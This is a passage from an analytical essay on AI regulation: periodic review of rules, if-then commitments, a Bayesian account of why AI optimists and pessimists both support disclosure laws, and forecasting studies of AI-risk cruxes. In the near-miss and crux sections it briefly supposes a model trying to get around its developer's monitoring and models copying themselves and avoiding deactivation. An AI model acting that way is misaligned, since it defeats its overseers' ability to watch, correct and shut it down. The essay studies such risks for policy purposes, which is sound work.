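The two agencies differed less in their research than in their legal duty to act on it. Congress had required the EPA to make a new decision every five years, and outsiders could sue if it didn't. The highway agency could legally leave a report unused. Two programmes can't prove that the legal duty made the difference, but later research supports that explanation. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University described their study of periodic reviews across the federal government. They found at least 40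 statutes that require such reviews, but agencies carried them out inconsistently. Reviews were more likely to happen when a statute required them at a definite interval, such as every five years, instead of asking for them "periodically".

Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid reviewing their rules. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. A rule is also hard to enforce if the agency may soon soften it, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. Groups outside government rarely press for reviews either. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies would rather keep a poor rule than plan around a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear they would lose if they had to contest the same rule repeatedly. In all the cases they found, the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the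 agency.

Planned review also encourages research, which matters for AI disclosure. If everyone regards a rule as final, researchers have little reason to study whether it works. A date for reconsidering the rule gives them and their funders a reason to have results ready.

### Automatic and discretionary revision

Governments can write a rule that adjusts automatically or leave officials to revise it. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, call the first approach "intrinsic" and the second "planned". The EPA's air standards are planned, because they change only when the agency acts. Bennear and Wiener's example of the intrinsic approach is the reserve of carbon permits in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a market for power plant emissions in the north-eastern United States. The system automatically releases more permits when they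 become too expensive.

Automatic revision is faster than discretionary review, but it can respond only to events that its designers foresaw. Bennear and Wiener advise governments to use an ordinary one-time rule unless its costs and benefits are likely to change much. If they are, governments can revise the rule automatically when they already have enough data to set the thresholds. Otherwise, discretionary review makes more sense.

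An automatic rule for AI might require outside testing for any company whose models reach a certain score on a test of AI research skill. Winter and Bullock recommend similar rules that take effect only after a specified event, which they call if-then commitments. The legislature would debate the rule in advance, so it would not need to pass a new law in a crisis. Optimists would face no burden unless the event they considered unlikely occurred.

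The threshold is hard to choose because current tests are a poor guide to what AI does in real use, and a company could train or test its models in ways that avoid the trigger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for open-ended standards, which let regulators respond without a law that lists the exact information needed to trigger action, because AI systems may change abruptly and the effects may spread quickly to other systems. A precise trigger could easily miss such a change. But an open-ended standard also gives officials discretion that many optimists don't want them to have.

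The US rules for all-terrain vehicles offer a compromise between the two. According to the Reason Foundation's *Keeping Auto Safety Regulations Current In a Rapidly Evolving Technology Landscape*, when a private standards body revises its safety standard for these vehicles, the US consumer safety regulator has 120 days to start updating its own rule or to say which changes it considers unrelated to safety. The regulator can still refuse the changes, but it has to respond. An AI law could work the same way, with a published capability test or a serious incident triggering the deadline.

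A sunset clause, another automatic device, ends a rule unless legislators renew it. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a conference report by the International Risk Governance Council, lists it among the standard tools. Optimists and pessimists could reasonably disagree about adding one to a disclosure law, for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The clause would reassure an optimist that the law could not become permanent by neglect. A pessimist would worry that the law could lapse because of an unrelated political fight, just when the reports were becoming useful.

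The GW Regulatory Studies Center has the most detailed recent proposal for discretionary review. Its September 2026 paper responds to a record of poor predictions: in a study of 13 EPA regulations, companies complied with nearly 70% of them in ways the agency had not expected. Under the proposal, an agency would publish three things along with each new rule:

- An "Adaptive Statement" would list what the agency plans to measure, so that researchers, companies and the public could criticise the plan and contribute evidence.
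- A "Decision-Rule Table" would state the value judgements behind the rule.
- A "Review Spine" would set dates for comparing the agency's predictions with what actually happened.

The paper treats the air quality standards as the closest precedent, but criticises them for mixing value judgements into the scientific record and for being reviewed on a fixed schedule regardless of events. The reviews it proposes would be nonbinding, which makes the proposal easier for agencies to adopt under their existing powers but also leaves them free to do what the highway agency did. The Reason Foundation's 120-day deadline would be a useful addition.

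### The review provisions in the AI laws

California's SB 53 contains a modest form of review. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether legislators should update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Office of Emergency Services will begin producing annual incident summaries the same month, but neither agency can change the law. New York's new office, by contrast, can widen disclosure by writing rules. Illinois's yearly audits do not include a review of whether the law requires the right things.

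The European Union has gone much further. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Act's provisions for incident reporting, codes of practice, regulatory sandboxes and regular reviews of the Act itself. Companies produce evidence when they test their systems, national and European authorities collect it, and the European Commission adapts the detailed rules. The Act requires a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that.

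None of this will help unless someone can interpret the reports. California sends them to an emergency management office, which does not specialise in AI. The EU's AI Office arguably has more expertise, but Deckenbrunnen and colleagues find that Europe still lacks the technical systems to turn thousands of separate tests into evidence regulators can use.

It also matters who assesses the evidence. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues approved of, one group assessed it and a different group decided whether to change the rule. The clearest example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. The board has since issued more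 than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out over 80% of them.

No AI law creates a body like this. New York's office will both receive the reports and write the rules, and the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which can amend the EU's rules. An independent board might be the best way to reassure optimists, who could trust its findings without giving it any power over companies. But it would need better information than the state laws now provide, because the transport board studies near misses as well as crashes, and developers don't have to report most near misses to the states.

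Even an expert body will have trouble if the law's basic terms are fixed. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek made this figure look obsolete within months, by spending under $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is also in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. The AI Act delegates more to the Commission, but its core definitions are still fixed. For example, it regulates models instead of companies, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

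Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. They accept that this makes important decisions less democratic, and they want legislators to limit the agency's scope and supervise it closely. Letting the agency update the definition would keep the law current, but an optimist might reasonably point out that the agency could widen the definition as well as narrow it.

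### Loosening as well as tightening

A libertarian who expects every review to end in stricter rules has no reason to support reviews. The air standards are fairly good evidence against that expectation, since the EPA relaxed some of them. But the EPA had a long record of research on familiar pollutants. With AI, a year without reported incidents could mean that the models are safe, that the safeguards worked or that companies failed to report what they saw. Officials who loosened the rules would take the blame if they guessed wrong.

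The EU's AI Act is a recent example of rules loosening for other reasons. In autumn 2025, the Commission announced that it would revise the Act before it had fully taken effect. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that the Trump administration had apparently put significant pressure on the EU, and that civil society groups feared losing protections they had fought for. Both writers were uneasy that each side seemed so sure of being right. Nobody could have based the revision on experience of the complete Act, so whatever its merits, it is close to what McCray and colleagues call changing without learning.

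This sort of revision makes the next one harder. If pessimists come to see "review" as a polite word for deregulation, they will try to put everything into statute, where it is difficult to change. The IRGC conference reached a related conclusion, that adaptation needs a credible commitment about the future and a balance between flexibility and the predictability that investors want. Every president since the 1970s has requested reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, attribute this partly to a mismatch between the goals of a review and the institutional framework used to carry it out. The goal may be to improve a rule, to decide whether it is still relevant, or to teach regulators to predict better. Legislators who order a review of an AI law should probably say which goal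 they want it to serve and give the job to a body suited to it.

### Whether there is enough time

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that transparency laws were the right first response to the risk of losing control of AI, because they would give legislators the evidence to write binding rules later. He thought detailed rules written too early might produce "safety theater". However, he also estimated that "powerful AI" was only one or two years away.

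Shakeel Hashim thought these positions were incompatible. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, he noted that California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He saw no reason to expect binding rules in less than a year, and thought Amodei was betting that Congress would suddenly start to function once it had more evidence. Hashim accepted that the political will for stronger rules was missing, but thought a company with Anthropic's beliefs had a responsibility to help create it.

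He also noticed that Amodei sometimes defended disclosure on the grounds that nobody yet knows enough to write good binding rules, and sometimes on the grounds that nothing stronger can pass. Better evidence would remove the first obstacle but might do nothing about the second.

Hashim's three years somewhat overstate how slowly legislators work. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, in August 2024, only 21 months after ChatGPT appeared. Governor Newsom vetoed it, then signed SB 53 exactly a year later. But after a law passes, legislators still need time to learn from it. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first official summaries are due in January 2027. A bill that responded to them would normally pass by that September and take effect in January 2028. Amodei's estimate, counted from his essay, runs from January 2027 to January 2028. So even without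 delays, the first Californian rules based on this evidence would arrive just as his period ends. The EU's first full evaluation would come more than a year later, and the EPA took twenty years to get from its review mandate to a limit on the finest particles.

Adaptive regulation suits the future that optimists such as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If AI takes decades to transform society, governments can review their rules several times and correct their mistakes, but if the pessimists with the shortest forecasts are right, there may be time for one review or none. In principle, faster change calls for more frequent reviews, as Bennear and Wiener point out, but reviewing a law every six months would achieve little if amending it took two years.

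The usual reply is Winter and Bullock's point that governments need years to build capacity, so they must start before they need it. A government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond proportionately. Officials also learn by handling routine reports, which would better prepare them for an alarming one. On this view, a forecast with a short timeline makes passing a disclosure law more urgent.

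That is a strong argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't apply to Hashim's proposal, which included stronger rules. An office of experts can't impose those unless a legislature has given it the authority. Amodei himself had moved towards binding requirements by the end of 2026.

If-then commitments are the most promising way to save time, because legislators could agree on a strict rule years before it applied. But both camps would have to settle now which evidence would justify the rule, who would decide when that evidence had arrived, and what would later count as a reason to repeal it. They had hoped disclosure would let them postpone these questions.

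## When each camp expects disclosure to prove it right

Optimists and pessimists can support disclosure without agreeing on what the evidence would have to show, partly because each side expects the evidence to favour it. People who think AI is manageable expect honest reports to contain little that is alarming, while people who fear a catastrophe expect the reports to alarm everybody. They can't both be right, but both have a reason to support disclosure until the reports arrive.

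### Why both sides expect to win the argument

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) shows that both camps' confidence can be rational. Its theorem concerns two people who start with different beliefs and will see the same evidence. Neither can expect the evidence to push their own belief in a particular direction, because anyone who expected that should already have changed their mind. But each expects the evidence to move the other person's belief closer to their own on average, and to move it further if the evidence is better.

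Each camp expects disclosure to prove it right because good evidence tends to point towards the truth, and each person's best guess about the truth is what they already believe. In the simplest case, people update their estimate of the risk by averaging it with the evidence. An optimist expects the evidence to be fairly reassuring, and so expects it to lower a pessimist's estimate. Better evidence gets more weight, so the optimist expects it to lower the estimate further.

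The optimist and pessimist from the earlier example show how this works. The optimist gives a severe world a 2% chance and the pessimist gives it 30%. Both will see a report that is right 80% of the time in either world. The pessimist can work out what the report will probably do to the optimist:

- A warning would raise the optimist's estimate from 2% to about 7.5%. Reassurance would lower it to 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.784), or about 0.5%.
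- The pessimist thinks the chance of a warning is (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 38%, which leaves 62% for reassurance.
- The pessimist therefore expects the optimist to end up, on average, at (0.38 × 7.5%) + (0.62 × 0.5%), or about 3.2%.

The optimist makes the same calculation about the pessimist:

- A warning would raise the pessimist's estimate from 30% to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%. Reassurance would lower it to about 9.7%.
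- The optimist thinks the chance of a warning is only (0.02 × 0.8) + (0.98 × 0.2), or about 21%, which leaves 79% for reassurance.
- The optimist therefore expects the pessimist to end up, on average, at (0.21 × 63%) + (0.79 × 9.7%), or about 21%.

The two estimates are now 28 percentage points apart. Both people expect the report to narrow the gap, the optimist to 19 points and the pessimist only to 27. More accurate reports would make both of them more hopeful.

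| Accuracy of the report | Where the pessimist expects the optimist to end up | Where the optimist expects the pessimist to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 2% | 30% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 21% |
| 95% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| 100% | 30% | 2% |

A perfect report would end the disagreement whatever it showed. The pessimist sees a 30% chance that it will prove the risk severe, and so expects the optimist's estimate after the report to average 30%.

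The theorem assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule, know each other's starting beliefs, and agree on how likely each report would be in each world. One source of evidence counts as "better" than another only if adding random noise to it could produce the other. When there are more than two possible worlds, Kartik and colleagues also assume, roughly, that one person leans consistently towards the worse worlds and that alarming reports are steadily more likely the worse the world is.

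In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, AI could turn out to be weak, manageable or dangerous. One person is sure it is weak, and another is sure it is either manageable or dangerous. A developer has to report whether it has abandoned its latest model. It would abandon the model if AI were weak, because the model disappointed, or if AI were dangerous, because the model frightened its staff. The first person expects the developer to report that it has abandoned the model, and knows that the second will conclude that AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype could reasonably worry about this kind of misreading, and so might not want the report.

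### Supporting disclosure to persuade someone else

A report that is right 80% of the time has no value for the optimist's own decisions, because even a warning would not change the optimist's choice. It can still be valuable to the optimist if a pessimist is in charge. Without the report, a pessimistic government would adopt strict rules, under which the optimist's expected loss is 10.2. The government would switch to light rules if the report were reassuring. A government that follows the report has an average loss of 2 in a mild world and 36 in a severe one, so the optimist's expected loss falls to (0.98 × 2) + (0.02 × 36), or about 2.7.

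The pessimist gains nothing by showing the same report to an optimistic government, which would keep light rules whatever the report contained. An undecided legislator is a better audience. A legislator who gives the severe world a 10% probability would choose light rules without a report. The pessimist estimates the loss at 30 in that case and at 12.2 if the legislator follows the report. But the optimist would prefer that this legislator not see a report, since it could only lead to stricter rules.

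The desire to persuade therefore supports the agreement only under some political conditions. Optimists gain the most from disclosure when they think strict rules are likely to pass without it, while pessimists gain the most when they think the government is undecided and would do nothing without it.

*Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch 2016) models a related reason for letting an opponent's idea go ahead. A principal and an agent share a goal but disagree about which policy will achieve it. For example, a mayor and a police chief might both want better relations with the public, but only the chief believes in body cameras. People work harder at policies they believe in, so the mayor often does best to let the chief try the cameras. If they fail despite the chief's best efforts, the chief has much less reason to keep believing in them. If the mayor instead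 imposed a different policy and the chief implemented it half-heartedly, they would both learn little from its failure.

Pessimists might accept a disclosure law without strict rules for a similar reason. If developers manage their own risks and their published records show them failing, optimists may find those records more convincing than another theoretical argument.

However, this reasoning applies to people with the same goals. In the blog post *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier to solve*, Hirsch warned that someone who opposes a change on principle may sabotage the trial. The AI dispute seems to be mainly about beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments by prominent guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and their ideas about cause and effect. Second Thoughts' *What Are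 the Real Questions in AI?* reached a similar view, with one example being whether a catastrophe could come without warning.

Disclosure is less useful for settling who should do what. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, but that their disagreement about who should be responsible for a risk was largely about values. More data would not settle a disagreement about values. Developers pose an even harder problem because they produce the evidence, and a company that wants to avoid regulation doesn't share the pessimists' goal of finding out whether regulation is necessary.

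Hirsch also listed areas where experiments are impractical because the stakes are too high, the results are too hard to measure, or the situation changes too fast. Catastrophic AI risk may well have all three problems. Publishing a test result is usually safe enough, so disclosure avoids some of the danger of a real experiment, but the results are still hard to measure and the situation still changes fast.

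Even a safe trial can backfire. Hirsch recalls speculation that John Boehner, as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, let Tea Party Republicans shut down the government to show them it was futile, but the faction came out of it bolder. Similarly, pessimists who tolerate light rules in the hope of seeing them fail could see the damage happen without changing anyone's mind.

People may also care less about the quality of evidence than the theorem implies they should. *Beliefs of Others* (Agranov and Detkova, 2024) tested the theorem in a laboratory. Participants expected new information to shift other people's beliefs in the predicted way, but they did not expect more precise information to cause a larger shift, although the theorem implies they should. If the camps think like this, they may be satisfied with vague reports that they expect to be persuasive, and may not press developers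 for better ones.

### The same warning can drive people apart

The theorem is about averages, so a particular report can widen the gap even when every condition holds. In the example, a warning moves the pessimist's estimate to 63% and the optimist's to 7.5%. The gap grows from 28 points to 56, although both have reasoned correctly and become more worried.

The size of the gap depends partly on how one measures it. If a report is right 80% of the time, a warning multiplies everyone's odds of a severe world by four, so the ratio between the pessimist's odds and the optimist's stays the same. But in politics people notice what their opponents do. Strict rules become the better choice when the probability of a severe world is above about 11%, so after the warning the pessimist feels sure that strict rules are right, while the optimist still prefers light ones. The pessimist may suspect bad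 faith, when the optimist only started from a lower estimate.

A second warning from an independent source would raise the optimist's estimate to about 25%, which is enough to justify strict rules. Two reports from the same company based on the same tests would count for much less, because a flaw in the tests would affect both. This is a good reason for several developers and outside assessors to publish results separately.

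If the reports are consistently alarming or consistently reassuring, one side will eventually be disappointed. An optimist who supported disclosure to calm pessimists has less reason to support it after repeated warnings. A pessimist who wanted it to create alarm may lose interest after several quiet years. Either might start criticizing the tests or try to narrow what companies must report. The agent failures of 2026 gave people an early opportunity to do so.

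### Near misses and silence

The theorem also requires both sides to agree on what a report would mean, and they often won't. Suppose a developer reports that its model tried to get around the company's monitoring and that staff stopped it. The pessimist sees a dangerous tendency and thinks such a report has a 60% chance of appearing in a severe world and a 20% chance in a mild one. The optimist takes the report as evidence that the safeguards work, because in a severe world the company would probably have missed the attempt. The optimist therefore puts the chance of such a report at 20% in a severe world and 40% in a mild one.

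If the report appears, the pessimist's estimate rises from 30% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. The optimist's estimate falls from 2% to 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.392), or about 1%. If no report appears, the pessimist's estimate falls to about 18%.

Both people could predict this. The optimist thinks there is about a 40% chance of a report, and so expects the pessimist's estimate to rise to about 33% on average. The pessimist expects the optimist's estimate to stay at about 2%. Near-miss reporting now looks to the optimist like a way to frighten people with good news, so the optimist could support disclosure in general and still sincerely oppose a duty to report near misses.

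Requiring companies to report near misses in more detail would leave less room for each side to supply its own interpretation. A near miss is much better news if the first safeguard stopped the model than if an engineer discovered the problem by accident three weeks later. It also matters whether the company then searched its records and found similar attempts that nobody had noticed.

A year without reported incidents is at least as hard to interpret. Suppose both sides agree that the chance of a serious incident in any year is 80% in a severe world and 20% in a mild one. If companies detect and report 90% of incidents, a year without a report should lower a 30% estimate that the world is severe to about 13%. If they detect and report only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 29%. So after a quiet year, a pessimist who distrusts the reporting system will have learned almost nothing,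 and an optimist who trusts it will wonder why the pessimist is still worried.

California's law leaves out most near misses, so a lack of reports under it is even weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Governments could reduce the ambiguity by measuring how often companies notice problems. For example, an auditor might stage a harmless violation and check whether the monitoring system caught it and whether anyone filed a report.

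### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of a larger dispute. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to look for cruxes. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

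There were 22 participants. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, and two subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

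Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and held about 35 moderated video calls. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments caused only part of even this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

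Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments. The sceptics thought a catastrophe would require many unlikely steps and distrusted long theoretical arguments about unprecedented events. The concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive the arrival of something more intelligent.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on a few dozen of the best, nearly all of which will be settled by 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how worried they would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how much learning the outcome should narrow or widen the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant.

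The strongest crux was whether a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The concerned group's median forecast was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair whose result was in the middle of the range:

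| | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 23 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19 points |

Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance of a positive finding and an expected gap of about 21.5 points. So the best crux the project found would remove about 5% of the disagreement. Most of that would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if the abilities failed to appear, while the discovery of a dangerous model would push this pair further apart. Other sceptics would react more strongly to such a discovery. The median sceptic would move from 0.1% to 1%, but thought the discovery very unlikely.

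Some participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. A few in the concerned group said it would make them less worried, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time. One sceptic pointed out that the abilities might be very weak, and their discovery would probably lead people to improve safeguards. Participants were similarly split over explosive economic growth, which the project defined as a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as proof that people could control it.

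For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. This matters for disclosure because most people will hear about safety reports only from experts they trust, and the camps trust different experts.

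The median participant in each group also expected that learning the US government required tests before release would not change their view. This is only weak evidence against disclosure, because the question was about whether the rule would exist, not what the tests would find.

The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. Most forecasts took about ten minutes. The study examined the cruxes one at a time, so it can't show how people would react to several surprises at once.

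The study gives more hope of agreement on policy than on beliefs about the risk. One sceptic said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. The groups disagreed mainly about when AI would do severe harm, and their forecasts were closer over longer periods. The sceptics put the chance of such harm in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

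### What later forecasts add

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some predictions from an earlier tournament, held in 2022, which showed the same split between experts and superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. An undecided legislator therefore can't use this record to decide whom to believe about the rest of the century. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk.

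*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which regularly surveys a larger group of experts and superforecasters, found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, which suggests that many of them could still learn from new evidence.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, both groups on the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June 2026, both groups thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

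So shared evidence can move people on both sides in the same direction. But these surveys mostly concern how powerful AI will be and whether it will cause serious harm. Someone can expect both and still think an existential catastrophe is very unlikely, as most of the 2023 sceptics did. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

 

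### Whether developers hold the evidence that matters

Disclosure can narrow the dispute only if it covers the questions on which each side's view depends. Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends mostly on the world outside AI companies: how quickly people and firms adopt AI, and how well society's defences hold up. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and they think strong AGI could come only from long experience of real-world use. A developer's safety report contains little about any of this. Surveys of businesses would be more useful, as would records of how quickly banks and hospitals fix security flaws.

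The *AI 2027* authors are more concerned with how far AI has taken over research inside the companies, which only developers can see early.

Automated research is also the best candidate for a crux the two sides share. In a passage quoted in the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. They also accept that if strong AGI arrives and spreads within the next decade, their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful.

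| Evidence | Whose view it could change | What California's law requires |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Both camps | No specific measure; confidential summaries of internal risks may touch on it |
| Whether models can escape human control | Both camps, by different amounts | Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Near misses | Both camps, perhaps in opposite directions | Reports of a few kinds only |
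| How quickly people and firms adopt AI | Mainly optimists | Nothing |
| How well society's defences work | Mainly optimists | Nothing |

The state laws therefore cover the pessimists' concerns better than the optimists', but they don't require a direct measurement of what both sides say would matter. Legislators could require one fairly cheaply. A company could give some research teams its best AI tools and others older ones, compare how long they took to get similar results, and report the difference every few months.

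### Agreeing in advance what a finding would mean

Opponents who expect to argue about a finding can write down beforehand what they would conclude from it. In the near-miss example, each side would publish how likely it thought such a report would be if AI risk were mild and if it were severe. Before any company's reputation was at stake, they would discover that they read the report in opposite ways, and they could look for details that both would interpret the same way.

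The wording has to be precise. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked whether avoiding deactivation meant that a model kept copies of itself running with several cloud providers or broke into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people's fears influence which version they imagine. Someone already worried may picture an AI resisting powerful governments, while someone who isn't may picture a harmless case that technically meets the definition.

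Nobody can make such a commitment on behalf of a whole camp. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team could commit themselves, but they couldn't commit Emily Bender, Eliezer Yudkowsky or a senator. Their commitments would still help undecided legislators, who could see whose predictions came true and would notice if someone changed their interpretation afterwards.

The joint metrics promised in the November 2025 Asterisk essay could help test which camp is right, but only if the camps forecast different values for them. They may not do so for some time, since even the *AI 2027* team thinks AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until it approaches strong AGI. If the forecasts diverge only when AI is taking over research, the results will arrive when pessimists expect to have almost no time left to act on them.

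A measure of research speed might separate the camps' predictions sooner, but each camp would have to say which values would change its mind. One reader of the essay asked what *AI 2027* would conclude if AI did 60% to 70% of research tasks while humans still supplied the important ideas. Without an agreed threshold, both camps could claim that result as support. Once companies learned which number might lead to regulation, they would also have a reason to keep it low, for instance by describing work as human-led when AI did most of it. An outside auditor would need to check the figures.

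There is some evidence that people with strong public positions will revise them. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Larsen's and Lifland's were both 2031. By the time of the joint essay, they had moved those dates two to four years later, citing recent events and improvements to their forecasting model. They had not necessarily changed their view of how dangerous AI would be, but the later dates went against the scenario that had made them well known.

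The camps could also use one of Winter and Bullock's if-then commitments to agree on a response without agreeing on how likely it is to be needed. For example, they could agree that outside testing would become compulsory if independent evaluators confirmed that a model had copied itself beyond its developer's control. Optimists could accept this rule because they think that will probably never happen, and pessimists because they think it probably will. Their opposite expectations would then lead both camps to support the stricter rule, as they do with disclosure, provided both committed before they knew the result.

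## How the agreement formed and what 2026 did to it

Events since 2024 provide a rough test of the case for disclosure. If the case is sound, people who disagree about AI risk should keep supporting disclosure as evidence arrives, and the evidence should help undecided officials choose what to do next. The case can be sound even if the two camps disagree on the next step and neither changes its mind about the risk. So far, the answers to these separate questions have differed.

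### From a veto to three state laws

SB 1047, California's strict 2024 AI bill, divided the AI industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that it was also supported by the Center for AI Safety and prominent AI researchers, who wanted guardrails in place before a catastrophe. Opponents mostly raised economic objections. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) lists Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna among the Democrats with similar worries.

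In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill targeted models that were expensive to train, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model wasn't used in a risky setting.

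A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing used to train them and puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Almost all of his objection to SB 1047 applies to it too. The most likely reason he signed it is that a badly drawn threshold matters less when the law requires only disclosure. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties. Neither law would cover a small, dangerous model. Newsom may also have found it easier to sign a bill that large companies opposed less strongly.

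In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He again defended disclosure as the right first step, arguing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them.

This account is slightly too simple, since Anthropic had cautiously supported the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. Amodei also admits that measures like disclosure "felt like all that was possible", which supports Shakeel Hashim's complaint that Amodei defends them on two different grounds.

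Some critics thought the new laws were too weak and others thought they were too expensive, but Adam Thierer's objection to large states setting national policy had the most political support. The Center for American Progress (2025) estimated that the moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, included the idea in a legislative framework that September. He also proposed letting AI companies identify federal rules that held them back, so that the government could suspend those rules. California's disclosure law passed while Cruz was trying to prevent states from regulating AI.

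### Two readings of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, the company said the model was too dangerous for public release and brought it to the Trump administration's attention on 7 April. SB 53 had been in force for three months, but it doesn't require a company to warn the federal government about a model it hasn't released. Anthropic voluntarily provided the evidence that did most to change the policy debate that spring.

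Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to the growing alarm in a May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because criminals don't have to wait for companies to reorganise around AI. They argued that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on whether society invests in its defences.

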